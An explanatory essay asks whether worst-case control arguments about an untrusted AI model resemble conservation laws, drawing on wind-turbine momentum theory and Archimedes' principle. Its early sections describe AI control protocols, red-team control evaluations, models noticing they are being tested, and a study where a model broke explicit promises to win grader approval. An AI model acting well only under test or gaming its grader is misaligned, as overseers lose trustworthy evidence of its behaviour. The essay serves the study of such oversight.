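# Treating an AI model as an untrusted black box: does worst-case reasoning work like a conservation law?

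## What does it mean to treat an AI model as an untrusted black box?

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs. Its behaviour usually comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use the term this way, and use "AI system" for a larger product that combines a model with other parts, such as user interfaces and content filters. They also describe how much work developers now give to models inside their own companies, including developing new models and some of the safety oversight. A model doing this work could cause a lot of damage, by accident or otherwise, so whoever deploys it needs some reason to think that it will not.

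In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues use "trustworthiness argument" for the claim that a model would not cause harm even if it had a clear opportunity, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. They use "control argument" for the claim that the model could not cause harm because of the checks and restrictions around it. Research on these safeguards is called AI control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad safety report from Google DeepMind, describes them as preventing an AI from causing harm even if its goals are not the intended ones.

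In its strictest form, a control argument treats the model as an untrusted black box. A black box is a system judged only by its inputs and outputs. An untrusted model is one that might be working against its overseers, so the argument cannot rely on its good will. The label is a precaution, like requiring two bank employees to open a vault, and does not imply that the particular model is working against anyone.

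### Why not rely on the model's goals?

To trust a model because of its goals, we have to know what they are. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, the most advanced systems have. Alignment is the effort to give AI the intended behaviour, goals and values, but in practice it therefore amounts to giving AI the intended behaviour.

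Training does not settle the matter, because it adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and two different goals that lead to the same outputs earn the same scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so collecting the coin and going to that place were the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

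The fixed spot was an accident of how the researchers built their training levels. A model could also learn to seek the approval of its grader, the process that scores its outputs. This substitute for the intended goal is more troubling because every task trained this way has a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model pursuing its grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Ajeya Cotra raised a similar worry in 2022, as recounted in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). She argued that a model that understands its own situation may "play the training game" instead of taking on its developers' intentions.

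Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate the two motives. They took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish the job. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewards, and this dependence had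 grown during training.

The experiment shows that researchers can learn something about what drives a model, which is a reason against giving up on goals altogether. But they had to retrain the model to learn it, and what they learned was limited to a tendency on particular tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, which is narrower than a general claim about its character.

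Ordinary testing reveals less than that, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the limit a precise form. The analysis starts from the policy, the rule by which a model turns inputs into outputs. Santos-Grueiro writes it as π(a | h, z): the probability that the model takes action a after a history of exchanges h, given whatever other information z it has. That other information may include signs that a test is under way. Any test covers only a finite set of histories. Take two hypotheses about the model's underlying aims, θ and θ′, and let D stand for a set of results that the test might produce. Suppose that

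P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible D.

If two hypotheses about a model predict the same test results, no way of scoring those results can tell them apart, although the corresponding policies may differ arbitrarily outside the test. For example, one hypothesis could be that the model is loyal, and the other that it is disloyal but behaves well whenever it sees signs of a test. Good results narrow the possibilities to policies that comply under test conditions, but they don't show which of those policies the developer's model has.

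The theorem assumes a model that can detect cues of testing and is flexible enough to act on them. Some models now detect such cues at least some of the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Casper and Mindermann cite the case of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which concluded that its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment because Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being evaluated.

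Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests still find real faults and establish limits on behaviour within the test conditions. Conclusions beyond those conditions would require evidence from inside the model, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, does not yet supply enough of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says it is unclear how far the newer techniques can compete with simple black-box methods. The refusal to rely on a model's goals therefore reflects the present evidence, and better interpretability could weaken the case for it.

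### Guarding the boundary

If we cannot use the model's goals as evidence, we have to reason from its contact with the world. The boundary is the set of all channels through which a system and the world affect each other. For an AI model, these include the text it returns and every tool, file store, network connection and person it can reach. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "access" for the channels through which a model can affect the world, such as internet connectivity, cloud computing and conversations with users. A model with access to cloud computing may be able to create new computing resources for itself, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. The narrowest kind of boundary is what Clymer and colleagues call isolation, where a small number of well-monitored channels carry all of the model's interactions with the world.

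A safety protocol is a fixed procedure that decides what happens to an untrusted model's outputs. Many protocols use a trusted model, usually a weaker one, which its overseers are confident is not working against them. In trusted monitoring, the trusted model flags outputs for review. In editing, the trusted model rewrites the outputs before anyone uses them. In resampling, the protocol sends the request to the untrusted model again. *The Oversight Game* (2025) counts monitoring and resampling among the main protocols in the field. It contrasts such outside checks with its own proposal, which assumes a cooperative model that voluntarily defers to people.

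A protocol that includes a trusted model still depends on trust in that model. Clymer and colleagues illustrate this with a watchdog model that checks the work of an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The control argument may rest on worst-case assumptions about the agent, but somebody has to justify the watchdog's reliability separately, with a trustworthiness argument. Overseers hope to vouch for a weaker model more easily than for a strong one.

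A developer can also look inside the untrusted model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware, inputs, internal computations and outputs as places to monitor, along with the chain of thought, which is the reasoning some models write out before they answer. Such monitoring may well improve a safeguard, but a strict black-box argument does not rely on it, because the argument allows for a model whose written reasoning is misleading.

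It is hard to check whether a protocol would hold against a hostile model, because the model at hand may be loyal or may behave as if it were. Researchers therefore use a control evaluation, a test of a safety protocol in which a red team stands in for the hostile model. A red team is a group of people or AI systems that tries to make a safeguard fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds a "blue team" to run the defence, and makes a well-designed evaluation of this kind a condition of any reliable control argument. For Clymer and colleagues, the red team has to list the strategies open to an untrustworthy model that pursues its best available option, and show that none of them succeeds. A red team can overlook a strategy, so its failure to break a protocol is limited evidence that the protocol is safe.

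### The worst-case claim

What a control argument tries to establish is a worst-case claim: a claim that risk stays below a stated limit for every policy in a stated set. For a protocol C, in symbols:

for every policy π in Π, risk(C, π) ≤ ε.

Here Π is the set of policies the model might have, risk(C, π) is the risk when a model with policy π works under protocol C, and ε is the limit on that risk. The formula means that the risk under protocol C is at most ε for every policy in Π, whether loyal, careless or hostile. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment period, which would make ε 0.001.

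A developer who trusts the training more could make a weaker claim. They could assign a probability p(π) to each policy that training could have produced, and show only that the average risk, Σ p(π) · risk(C, π), is below ε. A disastrous policy would barely raise this average if it were unlikely enough. The worst-case claim is false if Π contains even one bad policy, but it needs no probabilities over policies, which is a great advantage when nobody knows how to estimate them.

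An invented example shows how to argue for such a claim. Suppose that a protocol selects each output for human review at random, with probability q, and holds selected outputs until a reviewer has decided. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every harmful output and shut the model down at the first one they see. A model that never produces a harmful output poses no risk. For any other model, the first harmful output escapes review with probability 1 − q, and if it is reviewed, the model is shut down. The probability that anything harmful gets through is therefore at most 1 − q, whatever the model's policy. The argument doesn't depend on the model's goals. Reviewing 90% of outputs limits the probability to 0.1, and lowering that limit to 0.001 requires reviewing 99.9%.

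The result depends on the set Π, the boundary and the measure of risk. In the example, Π contains only policies that cannot predict the random draw and whose harmful outputs a reviewer can recognise. The claim therefore does not cover a model skilled enough to produce harm that reviewers miss. The boundary matters because the calculation counts only outputs that go through the review procedure, so 1 − q does not limit what the model can do through a channel that nobody listed. The example measures risk as the probability that at least one harmful output gets through. This does not limit the money lost unless we also know the most that the outputs that get through can cost.

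### Monitoring and control in current practice

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* is a good guide to how close developers are to being able to make such claims, since it draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. Casper and Mindermann take the word "control" from engineering, where it means managing a running system so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances and uncertainties, often through feedback loops. They report that nearly all of the most advanced AI systems use conventional monitoring, such as a filter that checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, though developers apply it with varying rigour. Monitors make mistakes and are vulnerable to deliberate attack. They can also become less reliable when developers use their outputs as a training signal.

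Controlling highly capable systems that may resist control is still a research problem. The 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, called for AI control arrangements that keep working even if the untrusted system actively tries to subvert them. The 2026 edition still includes, as a research frontier, ways for people and weaker, relatively trusted systems to monitor smarter untrusted systems together. It also encourages attempts to calculate how likely several safeguards are to succeed jointly. Casper and Mindermann consider it a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI overseers developers increasingly rely on. They also judge that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

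Physicists and engineers routinely make claims about every member of a large set, though such a claim about an AI model's possible policies may look too ambitious for so young a field. An engineer can reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without opening the casing, because no machine can create energy. In control-volume analysis, engineers draw an imaginary surface around a device and work from what crosses it, much as a safety protocol works from what crosses the model's boundary. Is the worst-case claim about an untrusted model the same kind of claim as "no machine can create energy"?

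## How does control-volume analysis get a result without looking inside the device?

The general statement "No machine can create energy" isn't enough on its own to calculate how much power a particular wind turbine can deliver. Control-volume analysis supplies the missing steps. Engineers draw an imaginary surface around a region, called the control volume, and apply laws such as the conservation of mass and energy to what crosses the surface. The result is a total, such as a force or a power output. Penn State's *Control Volume (Integral) Technique*, a teaching page on fluid flow, compares the region to a "black box" because the method ignores the details inside.

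An analyst can put the surface anywhere. *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem* (Gray, 2008) explains that the region inside it may move, change shape and contain solids as well as fluids, and that students have to learn the art of choosing a suitable one.

The "control" in "control volume" is meant in the sense of auditing. The term comes from German, and the historian Walter Vincenti points out that *Kontroll* can mean auditing, as in bookkeeping, as well as regulation. The word can be misleading here because AI control is meant to restrain a model, while a control volume does not restrain its contents.

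### From Bernoulli's jet to the MIT textbooks

Vincenti's book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) has a chapter on how control-volume analysis developed, which Gray summarises. Vincenti was an aerodynamics researcher for the US government for seventeen years before he moved to Stanford University and took up history.

Daniel Bernoulli's *Hydrodynamica* (1738) contains one of the earliest and clearest examples, a jet of water hitting a flat plate. The flow near the plate is complicated, but a modern engineer can find the force without working it out. The engineer draws a surface around the region where the jet meets the plate and counts the momentum crossing it. If 10 kg of water enters each second at 10 metres per second, and all of it leaves sideways along the plate, the water brings in 100 units of forward momentum (mass times velocity) each second and takes none out. The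 plate must therefore be pushing back with a force of 100 newtons. The pattern of the splash makes no difference as long as the water leaves sideways. If the plate were a cup that threw the water straight back at 10 metres per second, the force would be 200 newtons, so the analyst has to be right about what crosses the surface.

Leonhard Euler analysed a water turbine in a similar way in 1754, and Jean-Charles de Borda studied the narrowing of jets in 1766. In 1889 Robert Froude published a momentum theory of ship propellers, building on work by William Rankine (1865) and William Froude (1878). The theory treats the propeller as a thin disc that pushes on the water passing through it, and relates the push to the change in the water's speed. Engineering textbooks presented some of these results as solutions to separate problems, but none explained the general technique.

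Vincenti gives much of the credit for the general technique to Ludwig Prandtl of the University of Göttingen and his students. In 1913 Prandtl published a handbook article that applied control volumes explicitly and systematically to a collection of problems. His assistant Oskar Tietjens turned Prandtl's lectures into two books, which appeared in English in 1934 and used the method on ten problems, including the force on a pipe bend and the drag on various objects. Gray finds some of these analyses difficult to follow, and notes that one of the control volumes does not expose the force that the calculation is meant to find. A force appears in the balance only if it acts on the chosen region from outside, so a badly placed surface can leave out the force the engineer wants to calculate.

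After 1945, professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) completed the method and did most to establish it in the United States. Jerome Hunsaker and Brandon Rightmire included it in an introductory textbook in 1947, though they seem to have rarely used the equations elsewhere in the book. Ascher Shapiro's 1953 treatise on gas dynamics carefully derived the equations for gases whose density changes as they flow. From about 1955 the method spread through engineering courses and practice, and Gray reports that almost all introductory fluid mechanics courses for American engineers now teach it.

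### Why engineers needed the method

Prandtl's handbook article came 175 years after Bernoulli. Bernoulli already had the physics he needed to solve a problem about forces, so a lack of physics does not explain the delay, at least for such problems. Vincenti attributes it to the different jobs of engineers and physicists, and LibreTexts' *Preface* to an engineering textbook collects several of his remarks on this. Engineers want to make useful things, and they must predict how well those things will perform while still designing them. A physicist who wants to understand a flow is interested in the details that a control volume leaves out.

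MIT's notes on propulsion explain that a propeller's spinning blades leave a helical system of vortices behind them, which makes the flow at each blade difficult to calculate. A blade designer has to deal with this difficulty, but someone who only needs the propeller's overall performance can get it from a momentum balance and a few approximations. This shortcut saved more time before computers. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview with *Invention & Technology*, Vincenti recalls calculations that took weeks or months on desk calculators and would later take seconds.

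Engineers also have less freedom to put a problem aside. *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View* (Tomar, 2026) quotes the hydraulic engineer Philipp Forchheimer, who wrote that practical need forces technical tasks on the researcher. Forchheimer thought that a theoretically unsatisfactory solution was better than none if it was useful within its limits. Where theory was inadequate, hydraulic engineers often used coefficients they had measured but could not explain. Control-volume analysis is a different compromise, in which the laws are exact but the engineer gives up detail.

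Another advantage Vincenti mentions is that the method organises knowledge by physical laws rather than by known problems. An engineer who has learned to draw a surface and tally what crosses it can recognise the same kind of problem in an unfamiliar device, where one who has learned only separate formulas for jets, bends and propellers may be lost.

This explanation fits the early history fairly well, since people cared how well Euler's turbine and Froude's propeller performed. It fits less well with Theodore von Kármán's 1912 study of the vortices behind a blunt body, the earliest paper Vincenti cites from Prandtl's period. The explanation accounts better for why engineers made the technique systematic than for who first used it.

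### The balance equation

All of these analyses rest on one piece of accounting, which Gray calls the balance principle. Let B be the amount of some quantity inside a control volume. Then

dB/dt = G + F + N.

The terms are:

- dB/dt is the rate at which the amount inside is increasing.
- G is the net rate of creation inside, meaning creation minus destruction.
- F is the net rate at which moving material carries the quantity in across the surface, meaning inflow minus outflow.
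- N is the net rate at which the quantity gets in without any visible flow of material, as heat does when it passes through a solid wall.

Gray recommends writing F and N separately because N is easy to forget. For the amount of liquid water in a lake, rivers contribute to F, while rain, evaporation and seepage through the lake bed contribute to N. Melting ice contributes to G because it creates liquid water inside the region.

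The principle applies to anything that can be counted, and one of Gray's everyday examples is the number of burger patties in a fast food restaurant. Suppose the restaurant opens with 200 patties and receives 500 more. Customers carry 300 out and eat 150 at the tables. The net inflow is 200 and the net creation is −150, so the restaurant closes with 250 patties, 50 more than it opened with.

A balance equation can be written even for things that aren't conserved, such as burger patties. Gray writes that "No conservation laws are needed for the balance principle to be valid", and calls the principle a statement of logical necessity. Because the principle is bookkeeping, it doesn't rule anything out by itself. If an analyst counts more ozone in a factory than the inflow can explain, they can attribute the excess to creation, and they may well be right, since electric arcs and ultraviolet light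 both produce ozone. A balance equation limits what can happen only when the analyst knows something in advance about G, the creation term.

A conservation law supplies this knowledge, because it is a law that G is zero. The balance equation then becomes

dB/dt = F + N,

and every change inside has to show up as a flow across the surface. LibreTexts introduces each physical law by asking what the quantity is, how a system can store it, how it can cross the boundary, and how it can be generated or consumed inside. The last question is the one that would normally require opening the device. For energy the answer is that nothing inside can generate or consume it, whatever the device contains. This is how engineers can get a result without looking inside: the conservation law fills in the term that they cannot see.

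Storage is inside the device too, and conservation does not make it zero. A sealed box that runs a lamp may contain a battery, so an hour of light is not evidence against conservation of energy. Engineers usually handle this by analysing steady operation, where the amount stored is constant and dB/dt is zero, or by waiting long enough for any store to run down.

Knowing only the sign of G can still be useful. LibreTexts sets out laws for six quantities: mass, electric charge, linear momentum, angular momentum, energy and entropy. The first five are conservation laws. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out into less useful forms. Processes such as friction can create it, but nothing can destroy it, so its G is zero or positive, which is enough to rule out many machines. For the patties, G is zero or negative if the restaurant cannot make its own, so it cannot sell more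 than it had in stock and received.

Whether momentum counts as created depends partly on the analyst's accounting. Gray treats a force as creating momentum, so G is not zero when gravity pulls on the water in a pipe. LibreTexts treats momentum as conserved, which works if an outside force counts as a transfer of momentum into the region. Both methods give the same answer for the pipe. Calling a quantity "conserved" therefore requires an agreed list of the ways it can cross the boundary, including ways that involve no flow of material.

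A theory built on a true balance principle can still be wrong. In 1903, the engineer Osborne Reynolds made the principle, which was sound, the first axiom of a theory of the universe that was wrong. His is the earliest statement of the principle that Gray knows of.

### The limit on a wind turbine

The best-known result of this method in wind power is the Betz limit, which the German physicist Albert Betz published in 1920. It is also named after Frederick Lanchester and Nikolai Joukowsky. Under this limit, a turbine in an open wind can capture at most 59.3% of the power the wind would carry through the area its blades sweep if the turbine were not there.

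The control volume in the derivation is a stream tube containing all the air that will pass through the rotor. The tube begins well upstream, widens as the air slows down, and ends in the wake behind the turbine. No air crosses its sides, so air enters only at the front and leaves only at the back.

The theory replaces the rotor with an actuator disc, a thin porous disc that slows the air evenly across its whole area. Let A be the area of the disc and ρ the density of the air. The air has speed U far upstream, u at the disc and w in the wake. The derivation also assumes that

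- the flow is steady, frictionless and free of swirl, with constant density;
- the pressure in the wake has returned to the pressure of the surrounding air;
- the surrounding air is unlimited, so it can move aside freely and exerts no net push along the tube.

**Mass.** The amount of air in the tube is steady and nothing creates or destroys air, so the same mass passes every cross-section each second. At the disc this mass flow is

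m = ρAu.

**Momentum.** Each second, the air brings momentum mU into the tube and takes mw out. The disc must account for the difference, so the force between the disc and the air, called the thrust, is

T = m(U − w).

**Energy.** The air brings in kinetic energy at the rate ½mU² and takes it out at the rate ½mw². There is no friction, and the pressure is the same at both ends, so the turbine receives all of the difference:

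P = ½m(U² − w²).

The power is also equal to the thrust multiplied by the speed of the air at the disc, so P = Tu = m(U − w)u. Since U² − w² = (U − w)(U + w), the two expressions for P agree only if

u = ½(U + w).

The speed at the disc is therefore halfway between the upstream speed and the wake speed. Engineers describe the slowing with the induction factor a, the fraction of its speed that the air has lost by the time it reaches the disc. This gives u = U(1 − a) and w = U(1 − 2a). Putting both into P = ρAu²(U − w) gives

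P = 2ρAU³ · a(1 − a)².

With no turbine in the way, the wind would carry kinetic energy through the area A at the rate ½ρAU³. Dividing P by this amount gives the power coefficient:

C_P = 4a(1 − a)².

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to a:

dC_P/da = 4(1 − a)(1 − 3a).

The induction factor has to lie between 0 and ½, because at ½ the wake comes to a complete stop. In that range the derivative is zero only at a = 1/3. It is positive below this value and negative above it, so a = 1/3 gives the maximum:

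C_P = 4 · (1/3) · (2/3)² = 16/27 ≈ 0.593.

A turbine cannot extract all of the air's kinetic energy, because it would have to stop the air, and then no more air could get through. If it barely slows the air, plenty gets through, but the turbine extracts little energy from it. The turbine extracts the most power when the air passes the disc at two thirds of the wind speed. The disc then handles only two thirds of the air that would have passed through the same area without it, and the rest goes around. The wake speed is one third of the wind speed, so the air that does go through keeps one ninth of its kinetic energy and gives up eight ninths. The turbine therefore extracts two thirds of eight ninths, or 16/27, of the kinetic energy that would have passed through that area without it.

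A turbine with a rotor 100 metres across sweeps 7,854 square metres. In a wind of 10 metres per second, with an air density of 1.225 kg per cubic metre, the undisturbed wind would carry 4.81 megawatts through that area. At the optimum, the air passes the rotor at 6.67 metres per second and ends up in the wake at 3.33. The mass flow is about 64,100 kg per second, and multiplying it by the air's total loss of speed gives a thrust of about 428,000 newtons. Multiplying the thrust by the speed at the rotor gives a power of 2.85 megawatts. The energy balance gives the same power, calculated as half of 64,100 multiplied by (10² − 3.33²).

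An engineer who sees a rotor of this size advertised as producing 3.5 megawatts in this wind can reject the claim without asking about the number of blades, their shape or the gearbox. The bound C_P ≤ 16/27 holds for every rotor that meets the assumptions, so the engineer doesn't need to estimate which designs are likely. The worst-case claim about an AI model has the same logical form, with policies in place of rotors.

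### Which assumptions carried the result

The mass, momentum and energy balances apply to any flow of air, but deriving the number 16/27 from them also requires the assumptions about pressure and open surroundings. Those assumptions describe the flow at the boundary of the control volume, and either can fail.

Wake pressure was the concern of Liew, Heck and Howland (2024), in *Unified Momentum Model for Rotor Aerodynamics Across Operating Regimes*. When a rotor pushes hard against the wind, the pressure behind it stays below that of the surrounding air. The energy balance then has an extra term. With p₀ for the pressure upstream and p_w for the pressure in the wake, it becomes

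P = m[½(U² − w²) + (p₀ − p_w)/ρ].

Betz's assumption sets the last term to zero, so the turbine can take energy only from the air's motion. Liew and colleagues instead calculated the wake pressure from the equations for frictionless flow and a model of how far the wake extends before it mixes with the surrounding air. This raised the maximum power coefficient to 0.5984, at an induction factor of 0.345. For the 100-metre turbine, the limit rises by about 28 kilowatts, from 2.85 to 2.88 megawatts.

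The Betz limit is very nearly right for an open wind, but this is partly luck. Betz's theory breaks down at induction factors only about 10% above the optimal one, and beyond a = ½ it gives the absurd result that air in the wake flows backwards. Liew and colleagues compared their equations with detailed computer simulations of the flow and found a much better match at high thrust. Their maximum is more realistic than Betz's but less purely deduced, because it depends on a parameter for how quickly the wake mixes with the surrounding air. They estimated that parameter from simulations, although its value lies within the range that other researchers accept. Betz's 16/27 contains no measured quantity.

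The assumption of open surroundings matters far more. Turbines in rivers and tidal channels often take up a large part of the channel, and model turbines often take up a large part of the wind tunnel or water tank. The fluid going around the rotor then cannot spread out, so it speeds up to get through the remaining gap. In a frictionless flow, faster fluid has lower pressure, so the pressure falls along the channel, and the turbine can use that drop as a source of energy.

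Upfal, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *An analytical model for rotors in confined flow across operating regimes*, wrote the balance equations for a control volume with rigid walls. For a rotor that faces the flow directly and has a low thrust, their model reduces to one that Chris Garrett and Patrick Cummins published in 2007. The important quantity is the blockage ratio β, the area of the rotor divided by the cross-section of the channel. If the pressure is even across the whole outlet, the balances give a maximum power coefficient of

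C_P = (16/27) / (1 − β)².

When β is zero this is the Betz limit. When the rotor fills a fifth of the channel, it is 25/27, or 0.926.

The figure of 0.926 seems to conflict with the proof that a turbine can reach at most 0.593, so this case needs a worked example. A channel has a cross-section of 500 square metres, and its rotor sweeps 100 square metres. Water with a density of 1,000 kg per cubic metre arrives at 3 metres per second. At the optimum, the water passes the rotor at 5/3 metres per second and leaves in the wake at 1 metre per second, while the water that goes around the rotor leaves at 4 metres per second.

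The mass balance works out. The channel takes in 1,500 cubic metres of water each second. About 167 of these pass through the rotor and leave through 167 square metres of the outlet at 1 metre per second. Water leaves through the other 333 square metres at 4 metres per second, which adds 1,333 cubic metres each second and brings the total outflow to 1,500.

We need the pressures for the momentum balance. Because the water outside the wake speeds up from 3 to 4 metres per second, the pressure falls by 3,500 pascals along the channel, which pushes the water forward with a force of 1.75 million newtons. The pressure drop across the rotor is 7,500 pascals, so the thrust is 750,000 newtons. This leaves a net force of 1 million newtons, which equals the rate at which the water gains momentum between the inlet and the outlet.

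The turbine's power is the thrust multiplied by the speed at the rotor, or 1.25 megawatts. The energy balance shows where it comes from:

| Energy flow in the channel | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Kinetic energy entering | 6.75 |
| Energy supplied by the pressure drop | 5.25 |
| Kinetic energy leaving | 10.75 |
| Power to the turbine | 1.25 |

The first two rows add up to 12 megawatts, and so do the last two. Undisturbed water would carry 1.35 megawatts of kinetic energy through the rotor's area, so the power coefficient is 1.25/1.35, or 0.926. In open water, a rotor of the same area could extract at most 0.8 megawatts. The channel raises that limit by more than half without the turbine creating any energy.

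The formula assumes that the pressure in the wake equals the pressure beside it, which is only approximately true at this blockage. In their simulations, Upfal and colleagues found that the difference becomes negligible next to the pressure drop along the channel as the blockage increases. The exact figure of 0.926 is less secure than the fact that the limit rises steeply:

| Surroundings | Assumption about the flow | Maximum C_P |
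|---|---|---|
| Open wind | Wake pressure recovers (Betz) | 0.593 |
| Open wind | Wake pressure stays low (Liew and colleagues) | 0.598 |
| Channel, rotor fills 10% | Even pressure at the outlet | 0.73 |
| Channel, rotor fills 20% | Even pressure at the outlet | 0.93 |
| Channel, rotor fills 30% | Even pressure at the outlet | 1.21 |

The last value can be above 1 because the power coefficient is not a true efficiency. It compares the turbine's output with the kinetic energy that would pass through its area in an undisturbed flow, leaving out the energy that the pressure drop supplies. The rows use the same conservation laws but describe the flow at the boundary differently. The calculation for randomly reviewed AI outputs had a similar weakness, since it did not limit harm through channels that nobody had listed.

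Even an unchanged rotor can exceed the Betz limit when its surroundings change. Suppose an ideal rotor that reaches a power coefficient of exactly 16/27 in open water is placed in a channel with five times the rotor's area, and that it still exerts the same thrust for any given speed of the water passing through it. The same balances then give a power coefficient of about 0.80. The channel walls cause the increase, so studying only the rotor would not explain it.

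Engineers who test model turbines in tanks regularly face this problem and handle it with a blockage correction. In the version that Upfal and colleagues propose, the engineer measures the thrust and power in the tank and uses the balance equations to calculate the water's speed at the rotor. The engineer then assumes that the rotor would behave the same way at that local speed anywhere else, and recalculates its performance for open water. The correction depends on the assumption, which Upfal and colleagues call critical, that the walls don't alter the lift and drag of the blades. Upfal and colleagues tested the method against simulations and laboratory measurements.

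When a turbine in a tank gives a reading of 0.80, engineers therefore look for a flow they left out rather than conclude that the turbine is creating energy. They are right to do so only because they are much surer that energy is conserved than that their list of what crosses the boundary is complete.

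## What makes a conservation law hold whatever the mechanism?

An engineer can reject a perpetual-motion machine without opening the casing by reasoning from a general rule instead of from the machine's parts. Einstein (1919) made a similar distinction between theories of physics in *What Is the Theory of Relativity?*, an article for the London *Times*. A constructive theory builds up a complicated process from simple parts. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, uses the movements of molecules to explain how gases heat up and spread. A theory of principle starts from a general fact of experience and derives conditions that every process must satisfy. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, starts from the fact that perpetual motion is impossible.

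Einstein thought constructive theories were more complete, adaptable and clear, while theories of principle had more secure foundations. The Betz limit on wind turbines comes from reasoning from principles. But Einstein also wrote that when physicists claim to understand a process, they always mean that they have found a constructive theory of it. This raises the possibility that a principle such as "energy is conserved" only summarises what the known mechanisms do, and could fail as soon as somebody discovers a new one.

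### Two derivations of Archimedes' principle

The philosopher Marc Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, examines this doubt using Archimedes' principle, which physicists can derive in both ways. According to this principle, a fluid pushes a submerged body upwards with a force equal to the weight of the fluid that the body displaces. For example, a 250 kg metal cylinder, half a metre tall with flat ends of 0.2 square metres, hanging upright under water, displaces 0.1 cubic metres of water. That water has a mass of 100 kg and weighs 980 newtons, so the upward force should be 980 newtons. Both derivations assume an ideal fluid, which is frictionless and incompressible.

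The constructive derivation uses pressure. In still water, each layer has to support the water above it, so the pressure rises by ρg for every metre of depth, where ρ is the density of the water and g is the strength of gravity. If the cylinder has height h, the pressure on its bottom is greater than the pressure on its top by ρgh. The pressure on its sides acts horizontally and has no upward effect. With ends of area A, the net upward force is

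A · ρgh.

The cylinder's volume is Ah, so this is also the weight of the water it displaces. In the example, a pressure difference of 4,900 pascals over 0.2 square metres gives a force of 980 newtons.

The energy derivation doesn't mention pressure. Suppose that someone raises the cylinder very slowly through a distance d, using a force F that is only just enough. The work they do is Fd. The cylinder, with mass M, gains gravitational energy Mgd. Meanwhile water flows down into the space that the cylinder leaves. In effect, the cylinder changes places with a parcel of water of the same size and shape, with mass m, which sinks by d and loses gravitational energy mgd. No energy goes into friction, so

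Fd = Mgd − mgd,

and therefore F = Mg − mg. Without the water, the lift would take a force of Mg. The water must be supplying the missing mg, which is the weight of the displaced water. Lifting the 250 kg cylinder takes 2,450 newtons out of the water and 1,470 newtons under it, and the difference is again 980.

The energy derivation does not show how the water pushes on the cylinder, but it works unchanged for a body of any shape. The pressure derivation has to divide an irregular body into thin cylinders. Lange also points out that in the pressure derivation, the height, the area and the density enter at separate steps and happen to multiply out to the weight of the displaced water. In the energy derivation, the displaced water is a single parcel from the start, so it is no surprise that its weight appears in the answer.

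### Constraint and coincidence

A sceptic could say that the energy derivation is a useful shortcut but explains nothing. The derivation only needs to track gravitational energy. If conservation of energy is just a long list (gravity conserves energy, electric forces conserve energy, magnetic forces conserve energy, and there are no other forces), then most of the list is irrelevant to a cylinder under water. Lange compares this to explaining the electric force between two charges by citing the law of electric force and the law of gravity. The law of gravity is true but irrelevant, so adding it spoils the explanation.

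He then shows what would make the conservation law more than a list. The pressure derivation assumes that still water stays still. Newton's second law would allow an extra force that made undisturbed water circulate, pulling some parcels down and pushing others up, because the law requires only that a force produce the matching acceleration. No known force does this to water. If the conservation law is only a list, there is a separate reason for each force, and it is a coincidence that none of them makes still water circulate, just as it is a coincidence when two people go to the same shopping mall on unrelated errands.

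Conservation of energy could supply a common reason. The circulating water would gain kinetic energy, while the rising parcels would gain only as much gravitational energy as the sinking parcels lost, so the total energy would increase with no source. If the law limits what forces there can be, it rules out the circulating force, even if nature contains undiscovered forces.

Lange tests this by asking whether the law would still have held if there had been additional kinds of force. If so, the law is a constraint. It is a coincidence if it holds only because each actual force happens to conserve the quantity, in which case it might or might not have held with another force.

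A coincidence in this sense can still be a law of nature. In *Law*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Lange's example of a mere accident is that presumably no gold cube in the history of the universe is larger than a cubic metre. A rich enough person could have made that false by having a bigger one made. Nobody could break conservation of energy in this way, even if it is a coincidence, because everything people can build works by the actual forces. An engineer assessing a wind turbine can therefore rely on the law without knowing whether it is a constraint, because the turbine runs on known forces and all of them conserve energy. The distinction matters when the list of forces may be incomplete.

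A conservation law can be a constraint because it follows from a deeper principle. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a standard framework for the laws of motion, conservation of energy follows from a symmetry, namely that the laws are the same at all times. If gravity were weaker on Tuesdays, a machine could lift weights on Tuesday, lower them on Wednesday, and get back more energy than it had used. The symmetry rules this out without reference to any particular force. If the symmetry would have held whatever forces there were, so would conservation of energy.

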